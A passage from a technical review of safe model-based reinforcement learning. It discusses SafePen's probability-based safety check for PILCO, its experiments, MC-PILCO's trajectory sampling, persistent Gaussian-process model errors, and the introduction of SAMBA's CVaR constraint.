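The slow swing is the policy we want. With a good model, it has the lowest total cost for any penalty weight between about 1.7 and 15. Below that range the pendulum goes through the band, and above it the pendulum never swings up. With a poor model, the predictions for the slow swing are so wide that they overlap the band, and its expected penalty rises to 3. The slow swing then doesn't have the lowest total cost at any weight, because the quick swing has a lower cost at weights below 5 and hanging motionless has a lower cost at weights above 5.

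A user would therefore want a high penalty weight at first, while the model is poor, and a lower one later. Finding these weights by trial and error on a real machine would cause the collisions that the penalty is meant to prevent. The total penalty is also hard to interpret, because it does not correspond to any particular probability of an accident.

### SafePen's check

Polymenakos and Roberts (2017) first presented the idea in a workshop talk, *Safe Policy Search with Gaussian Process Models*. SafePen begins with a set $\mathcal S$ of safe states, which the user specifies in advance. The quantity of interest is the probability that every state in a trial is safe:

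$$Q(\theta)=\Pr(x_1\in\mathcal S,\;x_2\in\mathcal S,\;\dots,\;x_T\in\mathcal S).$$

This requires the joint distribution of all the states, but PILCO's moment matching only provides a separate Gaussian for each time step, with mean $m_t$ and covariance $S_t$. SafePen therefore uses the approximation

$$Q(\theta)\approx\prod_{t=1}^{T}q_t,\qquad q_t=\int_{\mathcal S}\mathcal N(x\mid m_t,S_t)\,dx .$$

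Each $q_t$ is the share of the predicted distribution that lies in the safe region. If the pendulum's predicted angle has a mean of 40 degrees and a standard deviation of 10 degrees, about 14% of the distribution lies in the unsafe band between 20 and 30 degrees, so $q_t$ is 0.86. With a standard deviation of 5 degrees, $q_t$ is 0.98. The calculation is easy when each limit applies to a single state coordinate, because the safe or unsafe region is then a rectangular box.

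SafePen then maximises

$$J(\theta)=R(\theta)+\xi\,Q(\theta),$$

where $R$ is the expected total reward, which is high near the target, and $\xi$ is the weight on safety. The gradient of $Q$ comes from the same chain rule as PILCO's gradient of expected cost. A high value of $J$ does not make a policy safe, since a large enough reward can make up for a low $Q$. The algorithm therefore checks $Q$ separately:

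1. Send random actions to the machine, record the data and fit the GP model.
2. Find a policy that maximises $J$ inside the model.
3. Calculate $Q$ for this policy.
4. If $Q$ is not above the threshold, do not run the policy. Multiply $\xi$ by a constant greater than 1 and return to step 2.
5. If $Q$ is above the threshold, run the policy once, add the new data and refit the model. If $Q$ was above a second, higher limit, reduce $\xi$ as well. Return to step 2 until the machine has learned the task.

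The threshold in the first experiments was 0.9, which allows a 10% risk per trial. Polymenakos and colleagues recommend starting with a fairly high $\xi$. The first policies are then cautious and usually pass the check, and the data they produce make the model more accurate. As $\xi$ falls, the optimiser can look for policies that perform better.

*Learning Robust Controllers Via Probabilistic Model-Based Policy Search* (2021) adapts the weight differently. It extends PILCO with a limit on the pendulum's angle and treats the weight as a Lagrange multiplier, like $\lambda$ in the constrained decision problem. It learns this multiplier and the policy together by gradient descent.

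### How good is the product approximation?

Multiplying the $q_t$ treats the time steps as independent. Suppose a trial has 25 steps and each is safe with probability 0.99. If the steps are independent, the whole trial is safe with probability $0.99^{25}\approx 0.78$, and a threshold of 0.9 blocks the policy. But if one trajectory in a hundred is in the unsafe region throughout and the other 99 never enter it, each step is still safe with probability 0.99, the whole trial is also safe with probability 0.99, and the policy should pass.

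Real trials partly follow this second pattern. A pendulum inside the band at one step is likely to be in or near it at the next. Model errors also persist, because the true dynamics are the same function at every step.

Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, tested this kind of product on simulated robots following planned paths past obstacles. In one example the true probability of a collision was about 1%, but the estimate from the product was about 20%. The estimate gets worse as the same path is divided into more steps, and in the limit it reaches 100% whatever the true risk is. SafePen's $Q$ therefore depends partly on the time step the user chooses, because halving the time step doubles the number of factors in the product.

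If the estimate is too pessimistic, SafePen blocks policies that it could have run. Janson and colleagues point out that the product can also be too optimistic. If each of the 25 steps fails on a different 1% of the trajectories, only 75% of the trajectories are safe, but the product is 78%.

With a strict threshold, though, this second error is small. The probability of at least one violation is never more than the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps, so

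$$1-Q_{\text{true}}\;\le\;\sum_{t}(1-q_t)\;\le\;-\ln\prod_{t}q_t .$$

If the product is 0.9, the true risk is at most 10.5%, provided that every $q_t$ is correct. The independence assumption can therefore reduce SafePen's efficiency, but safety depends much more on whether each $q_t$ is correct.

The formula also leaves out what happens between time steps. A pendulum turning at 5 radians per second covers about 14 degrees in a twentieth of a second, so it could cross the 10-degree band without being inside it at any recorded step.

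### Two cars at a junction

In the first experiment, two simulated cars approach a junction and the policy controls the accelerator and brake of one. The state consists of the positions and velocities of both cars. A collision occurs if both are within a set distance of the junction, for example 10 metres, at the same time. The reward depends only on the controlled car's position and is highest just past the junction, which favours driving through quickly. Each trial lasts 25 seconds, divided into 50 steps. Polymenakos and colleagues included only the junction experiments in the conference version of their paper and added two other tasks in the extended version.

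The study compared SafePen with PILCO plus a fixed penalty (PILCOPen). Each method had 48 runs of up to 15 trials. The cost in the table measures only performance, and lower is better. The study counts collisions rather than time steps.

| Method | Weight | Collisions | Trials | Collisions per trial | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePen | Adaptive | 30 | 526 | 5.7% | 8.89 |
| PILCOPen | 1 | 614 | 720 | 85.3% | 5.06 |
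| PILCOPen | 10 | 32 | 720 | 4.4% | 9.87 |
| PILCOPen | 20 | 81 | 720 | 11.3% | 9.96 |

SafePen kept its collision rate below the tolerated 10%. PILCOPen with a weight of 10 had a slightly lower collision rate, but the gap is small enough to be chance, and SafePen performed somewhat better on the task. SafePen therefore roughly matched a well-chosen fixed weight without the user having to find that weight first. With a weight of 1, PILCOPen's cars collided in most trials, and doubling the weight from 10 to 20 worsened both the collision rate and task performance. Polymenakos and colleagues do not explain why, but the heavier penalty may have made the optimisation harder.

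SafePen used 194 fewer trials than PILCOPen because it blocked policies that failed the check. In one run it rejected the first five policies and then found ones that passed. In another it was still rejecting every policy after 20 attempts. One of the 48 runs never tried a policy on the simulated road, so it was safe but the machine learned nothing.

### Which measure of safety to optimise

The check needs the probability $Q$, but the objective $J$ could use some other measure of safety that is easier to optimise. There is a reason to want one. The gradient of the product is

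$$\frac{dQ}{d\theta}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{dq_t}{d\theta}\prod_{i\ne t}q_i ,$$

so the effect of improving one step is multiplied by the safety probabilities of all the others. If ten steps each have $q_t=0.5$, that factor is at most about 0.002. The most dangerous policies can therefore receive the weakest push towards safety.

Polymenakos and colleagues tried three replacements for $Q$ in the objective: smooth penalties like those for the robot arm, the logarithm of $Q$, and the sum of the $q_t$. They ran each version 32 times, with up to 15 trials per run, and kept the same safety check. "Unsolved" means the method failed to propose a usable policy.

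| Measure in the objective | Collisions | Trials | Collisions per trial | Average cost | Unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability $Q$ | 12 | 327 | 3.7% | 8.75 | 0 |
| Smooth penalties | 8 | 412 | 1.9% | 9.19 | 0 |
| Logarithm of $Q$ | 4 | 166 | 2.4% | 8.78 | 4 |
| Sum of the $q_t$ | 11 | 315 | 3.5% | 9.28 | 6 |

All four stayed well below the tolerated risk, which suggests that the check matters more than the exact form of the objective. Polymenakos and colleagues chose $Q$ itself because it performed well and matches the safety requirement directly. The smooth penalties had the lowest collision rate and no unsolved runs.

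The sum can rank an unsafe policy above a safer one. A policy that is certain to be unsafe at one step and perfectly safe at the other 24 has a sum of 24, but no chance of completing the trial safely. A policy with $q_t=0.95$ at all 25 steps has a sum of only 23.75, although its chance of completing the trial safely is 28% under the product formula. The optimiser can therefore settle on policies that the check will reject.

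### Does adapting the weight help?

SafePen adds a check to PILCOPen and adapts the weight. To separate the effects of these two changes, Polymenakos and colleagues tested an intermediate version, PenCheck, which raises the weight after a failed check but never lowers it. All the versions in this comparison used smooth penalties.

| Method | Starting weight | Collisions | Trials | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
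| PILCOPen | 5 | 36 | 240 | 7.54 |
| PILCOPen | 10 | 0 | 240 | 13.31 |
| PenCheck | 5 | 0 | 138 | 14.45 |
| SafePen | 5 | 1 | 97 | 14.51 |
| SafePen | 10 | 2 | 138 | 12.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the check and the rising weight. With a starting weight of 5, they reduced collisions from 36 to none, and SafePen and PenCheck ran far fewer trials. The case for lowering the weight again is weaker, because SafePen and PenCheck had almost the same cost when both started from 5. SafePen's best result came from a starting weight of 10, where its cost was slightly lower than with the fixed weight, but it had two collisions instead of none.

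Polymenakos and colleagues conclude that adapting the weight gives similar or better performance and depends less on the initial weight. The claim about the initial weight is well supported, since SafePen was safe from either starting point and the fixed penalty was not. The numbers are too small to establish the claim about performance. It is also unclear how well the results carry over between experiments, because a fixed weight of 10 led to 32 collisions in the first comparison and none in this one.

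### Heating two rooms

The extended paper also applied SafePen to a building simulator whose parameters came from measurements at Oxford's computer science department. Two rooms share one warm-air supply. The first room starts at 15°C and the second at 20°C, and both have a target of 20°C. The second room must stay below 20.5°C, so the controller cannot warm the first room just by blowing in hot air.

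The state has seven variables, including wall temperatures, and the policy is linear. Every method started with 72 hours of data and then ran five 12-hour episodes, with one action every 15 minutes. SafePen had a tolerated risk of 5% and used the sum of the $q_t$ in its objective. The results are averages over ten repetitions:

| Method | Time steps in violation | Episodes with a violation | Temperature error (°C) |
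|---|---|---|---|
| PILCO | 26.1 | 4.5 of 5 | 0.94 |
| SafePen | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| PILCOPen, weight 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.24 |

Plain PILCO overheated the second room in nearly every episode. SafePen avoided this and was almost as accurate. The fixed penalty was equally safe but less accurate, even though Polymenakos and colleagues had tuned its shape and weight as well as they could. The errors varied by 0.3 to 0.4°C between repetitions, so the size of SafePen's advantage over the fixed penalty is uncertain. The task is also easy for a GP to model, because the simulated dynamics are linear and change slowly.

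### Swimming without straining the joints

The hardest test used the simulated swimming robot from the previous section, which has three links and moves through a viscous fluid by bending its two joints. Without limits on the joint angles, the robot often learned to bend its first joint with full force and use it as a single paddle. This earned a lot of reward early in the episode, but the robot then got stuck in that position, often with the motors still pushing. On a real robot this could damage the joints, so Polymenakos and colleagues set a maximum angle for each.

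Each method first collected ten episodes of random movement and then ran up to ten episodes with learned policies. The table gives averages over ten repetitions, and a higher return means better swimming.

| Method | Time steps in violation | Episodes with a violation | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PILCOPen, weight 1 | 59.2 | 7.4 of 10 | 10.63 |
| PILCOPen, weight 10 | 1.3 | 0.3 of 10 | 4.80 |
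| SafePen | 3.2 | 1.0 of 10 | 7.63 |

SafePen again falls between a penalty that is too weak and one strong enough to hurt performance. Violations occurred in 10% of its episodes, exactly the tolerated rate. But every policy that ran had a predicted risk below 10%, so the violation rate should have been lower if the model's estimates were accurate or pessimistic. With about 100 episodes in total, the difference could be chance, but the results show no sign of the wide safety margin one might expect from the product formula.

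### What the check certifies

Polymenakos and colleagues state that a policy that passes the check is safe according to the current GP model. If the model's error bars are too narrow, a dangerous policy can have a $Q$ close to 1. Deisenroth and colleagues argue that moment matching usually makes predictions too wide, which would partly offset such errors, but they do not guarantee this. Later work proposed replacing the check with proven bounds.

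If the dangerous region is small, a policy can pass the safety check even when the model is very uncertain and its predictions correctly reflect that. Suppose the predicted pendulum angle at some step has a standard deviation of 90 degrees. The forbidden band is only 10 degrees wide, so it contains at most about 4% of the distribution, and $q_t$ is about 0.96. Two such steps in an otherwise safe trial would still pass a threshold of 0.9.

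SafePen cannot check the random actions used to collect the first data, so those trials have no protection. The junction task used one such trial, the heating task six and the swimmer ten, and the swimmer's violation counts exclude those ten. For a pendulum next to a glass vase, the random trials could be the most dangerous part of the process.

The tolerated risk also applies to each trial separately. If every policy in a run of 15 trials had a true risk of 10%, and the trials were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be 79%. That may be acceptable for a joint that wears out gradually, but not for the vase. $Q$ also counts a brief touch and a severe crash equally as violations, whereas a limit on conditional value-at-risk accounts for the size of the safety cost.

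Finally, a blocked policy produces no data, so SafePen can change the weight and search again after a rejection, but its model stays the same. If the model wrongly predicts that every useful policy is too risky, SafePen has no safe way to correct it, as in the junction run that never got started.

### The SafePILCO software

SafePILCO, by Polymenakos and colleagues, is an open-source Python version of PILCO that includes SafePen's check. Users can separately replace each of its main parts, which are the GP model, the policy, the reward function and the environment. The original MATLAB version of PILCO contained hand-written formulas for every gradient, so anyone who added a new policy or reward had to derive its gradients too. SafePILCO calculates gradients automatically with the TensorFlow library. It also works with OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of test environments, which makes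 comparisons with other methods easier.

The package comes with five tasks without safety limits, ranging from a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill to the swimming robot. Three more have limits:

| Task | Tolerated risk | Maximum episodes | Blocked episodes | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars at a junction | 5% | 8 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Heating two rooms | 5% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Swimmer with joint limits | 20% | 12 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

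The last two columns are averages per run, over ten runs for each task. The swimmer's violation rate was well below the tolerated 20%, a better result than in the earlier experiment. The two results are not directly comparable, however, because the later experiment tolerated twice the risk and allowed up to 12 episodes instead of 10.

When there is very little data, fitting the model can give the kernel parameters extreme values. To avoid this, the package's documentation recommends fixing the noise level in advance, placing priors on the length-scales and signal variance, or collecting more random data before the first policy search. More random data makes the safety check more reliable, but the machine runs without the check for longer while the data is collected. If the predicted risk does not match what happens on the machine, the model may be wrong or the limits may have been specified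 incorrectly.

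## Predicting many steps ahead: errors in the uncertainty and their remedies, 2020 to 2025

SafePen approves or blocks a policy according to the predicted spread of the state at each time step. That spread can be wrong even if the GP is right, because carrying the uncertainty forward introduces errors. PILCO and SafePen replace the predicted distribution with a Gaussian after every step. They also treat the model's error at each step as independent of its error at the step before.

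### When the prediction is not Gaussian

Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*, constructed a simple system on which moment matching fails. The state is a single number $x$, and at each step it moves to

$$h(x)=\begin{cases}\operatorname{sign}(x)\,x^4 & \text{if } |x|<1,\\ x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A state between −1 and 1 shrinks quickly towards zero. Starting from 0.9, it goes to 0.66, then 0.19, then 0.001. A state outside this range never moves. If the starting state is Gaussian, the distribution soon consists of a spike at zero and two separate tails.

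Polymenakos and colleagues trained a GP on data from this system and raised the variance of the starting state from 0.1 to 0.6. When the starting variance was low, nearly all trajectories converged to zero, as moment matching predicted. As it rose, more trajectories failed to converge to zero, but the variance predicted by moment matching still shrank to almost nothing.

The same thing happens when the function is known exactly. The table follows a starting state with mean 0 and variance 0.6.

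| Step | True variance | Variance with moment matching | True share outside ±1 | Share with moment matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 20% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.00002 | 20% | 0% |

Moment matching computes the variance after the first step exactly, but a Gaussian with that variance, 0.45, has only 13% of its probability outside ±1, whereas the true distribution has 20%. At the next step, moment matching treats the missing 7% as states that shrink, so it underestimates the variance, and it repeats this error at each later step. By step 5, it predicts that the state is almost certainly within 1 of zero, although the true probability is 80%.

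SafePen's product, about 0.81, would do better here because it also includes the early steps, when the predicted spread is still wide. Those steps would give no such warning if the system started safely and only later split into safe and unsafe groups.

Deisenroth and colleagues expected moment matching's predictions to tend to be too wide, but this example shows that they can also be too narrow. How often this happens depends on the dynamics. When Polymenakos and colleagues also tested a GP whose predictions stayed close to Gaussian for ten steps, almost all of 100 sampled trajectories fell within two predicted standard deviations. Moment matching is more doubtful for a pendulum near upright, because it might fall to either side.

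### A bound for any shape

Polymenakos and colleagues proposed a bound that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It starts from a single predicted path $\hat x_0,\hat x_1,\dots$, which can be the path of means from moment matching. Around each point it places a region $I_t$ containing all states within a distance $K_t$. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the actual state and the predicted one. Then

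$$P(e_{t+1}>K_{t+1})\;\le\;P\!\left(\sup_{x\in I_t}\big|\hat x_{t+1}-f(x,u_t)\big|>K_{t+1}\right)P(e_t\le K_t)\;+\;P(e_t>K_t).$$

The state can be outside the region at step $t+1$ in two ways. It may already have been outside at step $t$, and the last term counts all such cases as still outside at step $t+1$. Otherwise it was inside $I_t$, and the bound assumes the worst case, that it was at the point from which the dynamics $f$ carry it farthest from the prediction. The "sup" is that largest distance.

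The function $f$ is random, so the largest distance is random too. A known inequality bounds the probability that this distance exceeds $K_{t+1}$. The bound depends on the GP's largest mean deviation and variance within the region, and on how quickly the function can vary there. The algorithm picks the smallest $K_{t+1}$ that keeps the bound below a chosen tolerance, such as 10%, and moves on to the next step. If none of the regions touches the unsafe states, the policy passes.

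Polymenakos and colleagues suggested using this test instead of SafePen's moment-matching check, but they did not run it inside a learning loop. The guarantee also assumes that the real dynamics are drawn from the GP and that the kernel parameters are known, so it covers errors in propagating the uncertainty but not errors from a GP that misrepresents the real system.

They did compare the bounds with simulated systems. In the mountain-car task, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, they trained a GP on 500 random actions and computed 90% bounds for a fixed sequence of five actions. Of 1,000 simulated trajectories, 91.6% stayed within the bounds. Worst-case bounds would normally contain a larger share, so errors in the learned model may have reduced the margin.

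The bounds widened quickly, from ±0.020 to ±0.225 for the car's position and from ±0.020 to ±0.595 for its velocity. In the last step the predicted velocity was −0.05, so the interval included velocities in both directions.

Feedback can keep the bounds narrow. Polymenakos and colleagues tested several small systems with a controller over five transitions. They trained each GP on 300 samples and again allowed 10% violations. Here a violation is a transition that ends outside the predicted bounds, whether or not the state it reaches is dangerous.

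| System | State dimensions | Share of transitions outside the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no control | 1 | 7.3% |
| Linear, stabilising controller | 1 | 9.0% |
| Linear, one input | 2 | 8.4% |
| Linear, two inputs | 2 | 9.6% |
| Quadratic, controller learned by PILCO | 2 | 3.5% |
| Linear, two inputs | 3 | 6.6% |

All six stayed under 10%. With the PILCO controller, the bound on the first coordinate shrank from 0.165 to 0.005, which confirmed that the controller pulled the system towards its target. In the three-dimensional system, one coordinate's bound did not shrink, although the true dynamics were contracting.

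Finding the largest deviation within a region requires a search that repeatedly divides the region into smaller pieces. In the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. Polymenakos and colleagues tested only systems with three or fewer dimensions, whereas the unicycle that PILCO learned to control had twelve.

### Simulating many trajectories: MC-PILCO

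Simulating many trajectories from the model also avoids the Gaussian approximation, because the simulated states need not follow a Gaussian distribution. MC-PILCO, which Amadio and colleagues introduced in 2021, simulates 400 trajectories, called particles, at a time. It draws each particle's next state from the Gaussian that the GP predicts, and it estimates the policy's expected cost by averaging the cost over the particles. In the example with $x^4$, about 80 of the 400 particles would start outside ±1 and stay there.

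Policy search also needs a gradient, and it is not obvious how to differentiate a random draw. MC-PILCO uses the reparameterisation trick, which separates the randomness from the policy. It first draws a standard Gaussian number $\epsilon$ and then computes

$$x_{t+1}=\mu_{t+1}+L_{t+1}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\mu_{t+1}$ is the GP's predicted mean and $L_{t+1}$ is a matrix square root of its covariance. With $\epsilon$ held fixed, the next state is an ordinary differentiable function of the policy's parameters, so software can compute the gradient automatically through the whole trajectory.

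Sampling does not need the closed-form formulas that moment matching requires. The GP can therefore have any kernel, and the policy can be any differentiable function, including a neural network. The cost does not need a formula for its expected value under a Gaussian, and the starting states can have any distribution.

Sampling also makes it possible to simulate the machine's sensors. Many robots measure only positions and estimate velocities from them, with some delay. Amadio and colleagues trained one policy as if there were no delay and another on simulated, delayed estimates. The two did about equally well inside the model. On a simulated cart-pole with realistic sensors, the policy trained on delayed estimates succeeded in all 400 runs, while the other failed in several.

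Amadio and colleagues cite two earlier attempts to sample trajectories that went badly. One got stuck in local minima, and the other, from 2018, had gradients that exploded in size and pointed in random directions. They made two changes to the optimisation. They used a wider cost function, which still has a usable slope far from the target, and they added dropout, which randomly switches off a quarter of the policy's weights and is gradually phased out as training settles. The wider cost function raised the success rate after five trials from 70% to 82%, a difference small enough to be chance, and dropout raised it from 82% to 100%.

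### How MC-PILCO compares with PILCO

Amadio and colleagues ran three methods 50 times each on the simulated cart-pole, all with the squared exponential kernel. Each trial lasted three seconds. A trial succeeded if the cart was within 10 cm of its target and the pole within 10 degrees of upright throughout the last second.

| Successful runs after | PILCO | Black-DROPS | MC-PILCO |
|---|---|---|---|
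| 1 trial | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 trials | 4% | 4% | 14% |
| 3 trials | 20% | 30% | 76% |
| 4 trials | 36% | 68% | 98% |
| 5 trials | 42% | 86% | 100% |

PILCO's 42% is far below the 95% that Deisenroth and colleagues reported after a similar amount of experience. The two tests used different time steps and definitions of success, so the figures are not directly comparable. The table also doesn't show how much sampling alone helps, because MC-PILCO also uses dropout and has a different optimiser and cost function. MC-PILCO still reached 70% without dropout and with the narrower cost function, which suggests that those two changes alone don't explain its advantage.

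A second experiment tested the Gaussian approximation more directly. The cart could start almost anywhere within about two metres of the centre, so the best direction for the first push depended on the starting position. MC-PILCO learned to push in either direction and succeeded from all nine test positions. PILCO always pushed the same way and failed when the cart started far from the centre. This was a single example, and Amadio and colleagues had chosen a random seed for which PILCO found a solution.

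Sampling takes a lot of computation. The work for one policy evaluation grows with the number of particles, steps and GPs, and with the square of the number of training samples. For the cart-pole with 300 training samples, that is roughly nine billion operations. MC-PILCO halves this by learning only the changes in velocity and calculating the positions from them. Five trials took MC-PILCO 2,060 seconds on average and PILCO 1,692. Giving PILCO more computing time did not improve its success rate. Because the particles are independent, a graphics processor can simulate them in parallel, and the time per evaluation then hardly depends on their number.

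MC-PILCO's computing time grew in proportion to the number of state dimensions, while PILCO's grew at least with the square of that number. Amadio and colleagues used MC-PILCO on a simulated robot arm with six joints and twelve state dimensions. After two trials, or eight seconds of experience, the arm traced a circle with an average error of 0.65 mm. The controller that collected the first data was off by 141 mm.

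### Results on real machines

Amadio and colleagues also tested MC-PILCO on two real systems. One was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pendulum swings freely from the arm's end. MC-PILCO learned to swing the pendulum up in six three-second trials with the squared exponential kernel and in three with a kernel based on the equations of motion. The cost function penalised turning the arm more than 135 degrees either way, which could have damaged the machine. The arm stayed within this limit in every trial.

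The other system was a plate that two motors tilt to bring a ball to the centre. MC-PILCO needed 11.33 seconds of experience. In ten tests from different starting points, the ball came to rest an average of 1 cm from the centre, less than the ball's radius.

A robotics competition allowed comparison with other teams' methods. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the second "AI Olympics", held in 2024. The task was to swing up and balance a real double pendulum while its motors gave it unexpected pushes. In the acrobot version only the elbow joint drives the motion, and in the pendubot version only the shoulder does. Each method had ten attempts. The score also accounts for speed, energy use and smoothness, and has a maximum of 1.

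| Method | Acrobot successes | Acrobot score | Pendubot successes | Pendubot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-PILCO | 10 | 0.36 | 10 | 0.64 |
| AR-EAPO | 8 | 0.34 | 10 | 0.65 |
| HistorySAC | 1 | 0.03 | 7 | 0.34 |
| EvolSAC | 0 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.07 |

The other three methods are model-free. Only MC-PILCO succeeded every time on both machines, although its margin over AR-EAPO was small. EvolSAC's team could not attend, so it did not adjust its controller to the machine on site.

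In the simulation round, MC-PILCO had been the least robust of the four. Its robustness score on the acrobot was 0.24, compared with 0.69 to 0.75 for the others, and it was sensitive to errors in the physical parameters. For the hardware round, the team trained it on data from the real pendulum, so it could learn effects that the simulator left out. They also trained it against simulated pushes drawn from the same distribution as the real ones. Its success on hardware therefore seems to come from an accurate model rather than from robustness to model errors.

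The third competition, in 2025, required a policy that works from any starting position. Turcato, Calì and colleagues (2025), in *Learning global control of underactuated systems with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, first trained MC-PILCO from the hanging position and then gradually widened the range of starting states. In simulation, this approach scored 0.468 on the pendubot and 0.292 on the acrobot. Although sampling can represent widely spread states, training on the full range from the first trial scored only 0.1 and 0.21, because the gradients were too noisy while the model was still poor.

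While learning, MC-PILCO can also try policies that perform worse than the controller they replace. *Hierarchical Topology-Aware Planning and Control of Underwater Vehicle-Manipulator Systems in Confined Environments* (2026) applied the method to an underwater vehicle with a robot arm. The typical position error was 0.329 m with the conventional controller that collected the first data, 0.404 m with the first policy MC-PILCO learned, and 0.065 m after six trials. In a confined space, the vehicle might have hit a wall under that first policy.

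### Errors that persist from step to step

All these results measure how well the policies did their tasks. A safety check also needs the particles' spread to be accurate, and MC-PILCO shares a flaw with PILCO that can make it inaccurate. It draws a new model error for each particle at every step, although a real model error can persist from one step to the next. For example, if the real pendulum is slightly heavier than the model predicts, it is heavier at every step.

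Suppose a model's prediction has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each step, and the errors add up over 25 steps. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of $0.1\times\sqrt{25}=0.5$. If the error is the same at every step, the total has a standard deviation of $0.1\times 25=2.5$. The chance that the total exceeds +1 is 2% in the first case and 34% in the second. A correlation of only 0.1 between any two steps raises the chance from 2% to 14%.

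*On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Hewing, Arcari and colleagues, 2019) explains when errors persist in this way. A GP's errors at two inputs are strongly correlated if the inputs are close together relative to the length-scale. The model error therefore acts like a constant offset when the length-scale is long, and like independent noise at each step when it is very short. A slowly moving pendulum sampled 20 times a second stays within one length-scale for many steps, so the model's errors persist.

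One of their examples is the system

$$x_{k+1}=0.95\,x_k+\theta+w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is system noise and $\theta$ is an unknown offset. The factor 0.95 pulls the state back towards zero. If $\theta$ has a standard deviation of 0.1 and stays the same throughout, its contribution to the state eventually has a standard deviation of 2.0. If the simulation draws a new $\theta$ at every step, the figure is only 0.32. Damping keeps the errors from growing without limit, but the fresh draws still understate them by a factor of six.

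Fresh draws can also overstate the spread. If the factor were −0.95, the state would change sign at every step and the effects of a constant offset would mostly cancel. The state's long-run standard deviation would be 0.05, while fresh draws would again give 0.32. Slow drift in one direction is more dangerous because it can carry a machine towards a limit.

Persistent errors affect SafePen's risk estimate in two opposite ways. They concentrate the violations in a few trajectories, which makes the product of the $q_t$ too pessimistic, but they also widen the true spread at each step, so the $q_t$ themselves are too high. In the 25-step example with a safety limit at +1, the product would give a risk of about 15%. The true risk would be about 3% if the errors were independent from step to step, and 34% if they were constant. SafePen can therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk, depending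 on how correlated the errors are across steps, which its check ignores.

The bound of Polymenakos and colleagues is much less sensitive to this. Its first term multiplies two probabilities as though the dynamics at the next step were independent of how the state got there. Dropping the factor $P(e_t\le K_t)$ removes the need for independence, because the worst case within the region covers whatever the true function is. It also loosens the bound slightly, by at most a quarter of a percentage point per step with a 10% tolerance.

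### Drawing one function for each trajectory

The remedy for sampling methods is to draw a whole function from the GP and use it for an entire trajectory. Each function is one hypothesis about how the machine behaves. If it models the pendulum as slightly too heavy at some angle, it does so every time the pendulum passes that angle. Different trajectories use different functions, so together they still represent the model uncertainty. The simulation should still draw the system noise afresh at each step.

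Hewing and colleagues describe an exact way to do this without writing down the function. After drawing the next state, the simulation adds that transition to the GP's data as if it were a real observation. It then draws the following state from the updated GP, which keeps later draws consistent with earlier ones. The computation grows with the cube of the number of steps.

A faster method approximates the GP by a weighted sum of fixed functions, such as cosines, and draws the weights once per trajectory. This gives an explicit formula that the simulation can evaluate at any state, so computation grows only linearly with the number of steps. Hewing and colleagues found that ten such functions gave almost the same results as the exact method in simple examples, but they expect realistic problems to need hundreds or a few thousand.

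This approximation can become poor when there are many more data points than functions in the sum. Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes*, avoid the problem by drawing a function $f$ from the GP as it was before any data and then correcting it:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=f(x)+k(x,X)\,(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\big(y-f(X)-\varepsilon\big).$$

Here $X$ and $y$ are the real inputs and observations, and $\varepsilon$ is a draw of the measurement noise. The last bracket is the difference between the machine's observed outputs and those the drawn function would have produced. The kernel spreads the correction to nearby inputs.

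The earlier example has one observation, $y=1$ at $x=0$, a length-scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. If the drawn function is −0.3 at 0 and the noise draw is 0.1, the gap is 1.2, and the correction raises the function at 0 to 0.79. At $x=3$ the correction is only 0.01, so the function barely changes there. Far from the data, each trajectory therefore follows the dynamics given by its own drawn function throughout.

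The function is an explicit formula, so a computer can also differentiate the trajectory's cost with respect to the policy's parameters. *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory* (2022) describes this kind of policy search as a variant of PILCO.

Some methods account for the correlation without sampling. Hewing and colleagues linearise the dynamics around the mean path and track the covariance between all pairs of steps. This approximation was almost perfect for the constant offset but inaccurate when the unknown quantity multiplied the state. *The Past Does Matter* (Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart, 2022) extended the analysis to continuous-time models and proposed a piecewise linear approximation of the GP.

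MC-PILCO has not adopted these remedies. The 2025 versions by Turcato and colleagues and by Cali' and colleagues still draw each step separately from the GP's one-step prediction. This may do little harm when learning a task, since a policy that fails because the predictions were too narrow still produces data that improves the model. But near a safety limit, such a failure could violate the limit.

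## Limiting tail risk: SAMBA's CVaR constraint, 2020 to 2022

SAMBA ("safe model-based and active" reinforcement learning) limits the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of a safety cost that grows with danger, whereas SafePen limits the probability of a violation. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues released a first version in 2020 and a revised journal version in 2022. The method keeps PILCO's two loops and GP dynamics model but trains a neural-network policy on trajectories sampled from that model.

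### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Let $Z$ be the total safety cost of one trajectory. The value-at-risk at risk level $\alpha$ is the smallest threshold that the cost stays within with probability at least $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\{z : P(Z\le z)\ge\alpha\}.$$

CVaR is the average cost over the worst $(1-\alpha)$ share of outcomes. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that it is also the solution of a small minimisation problem:

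$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\nu}\left\{\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\nu)^+\big]\right\}.$$

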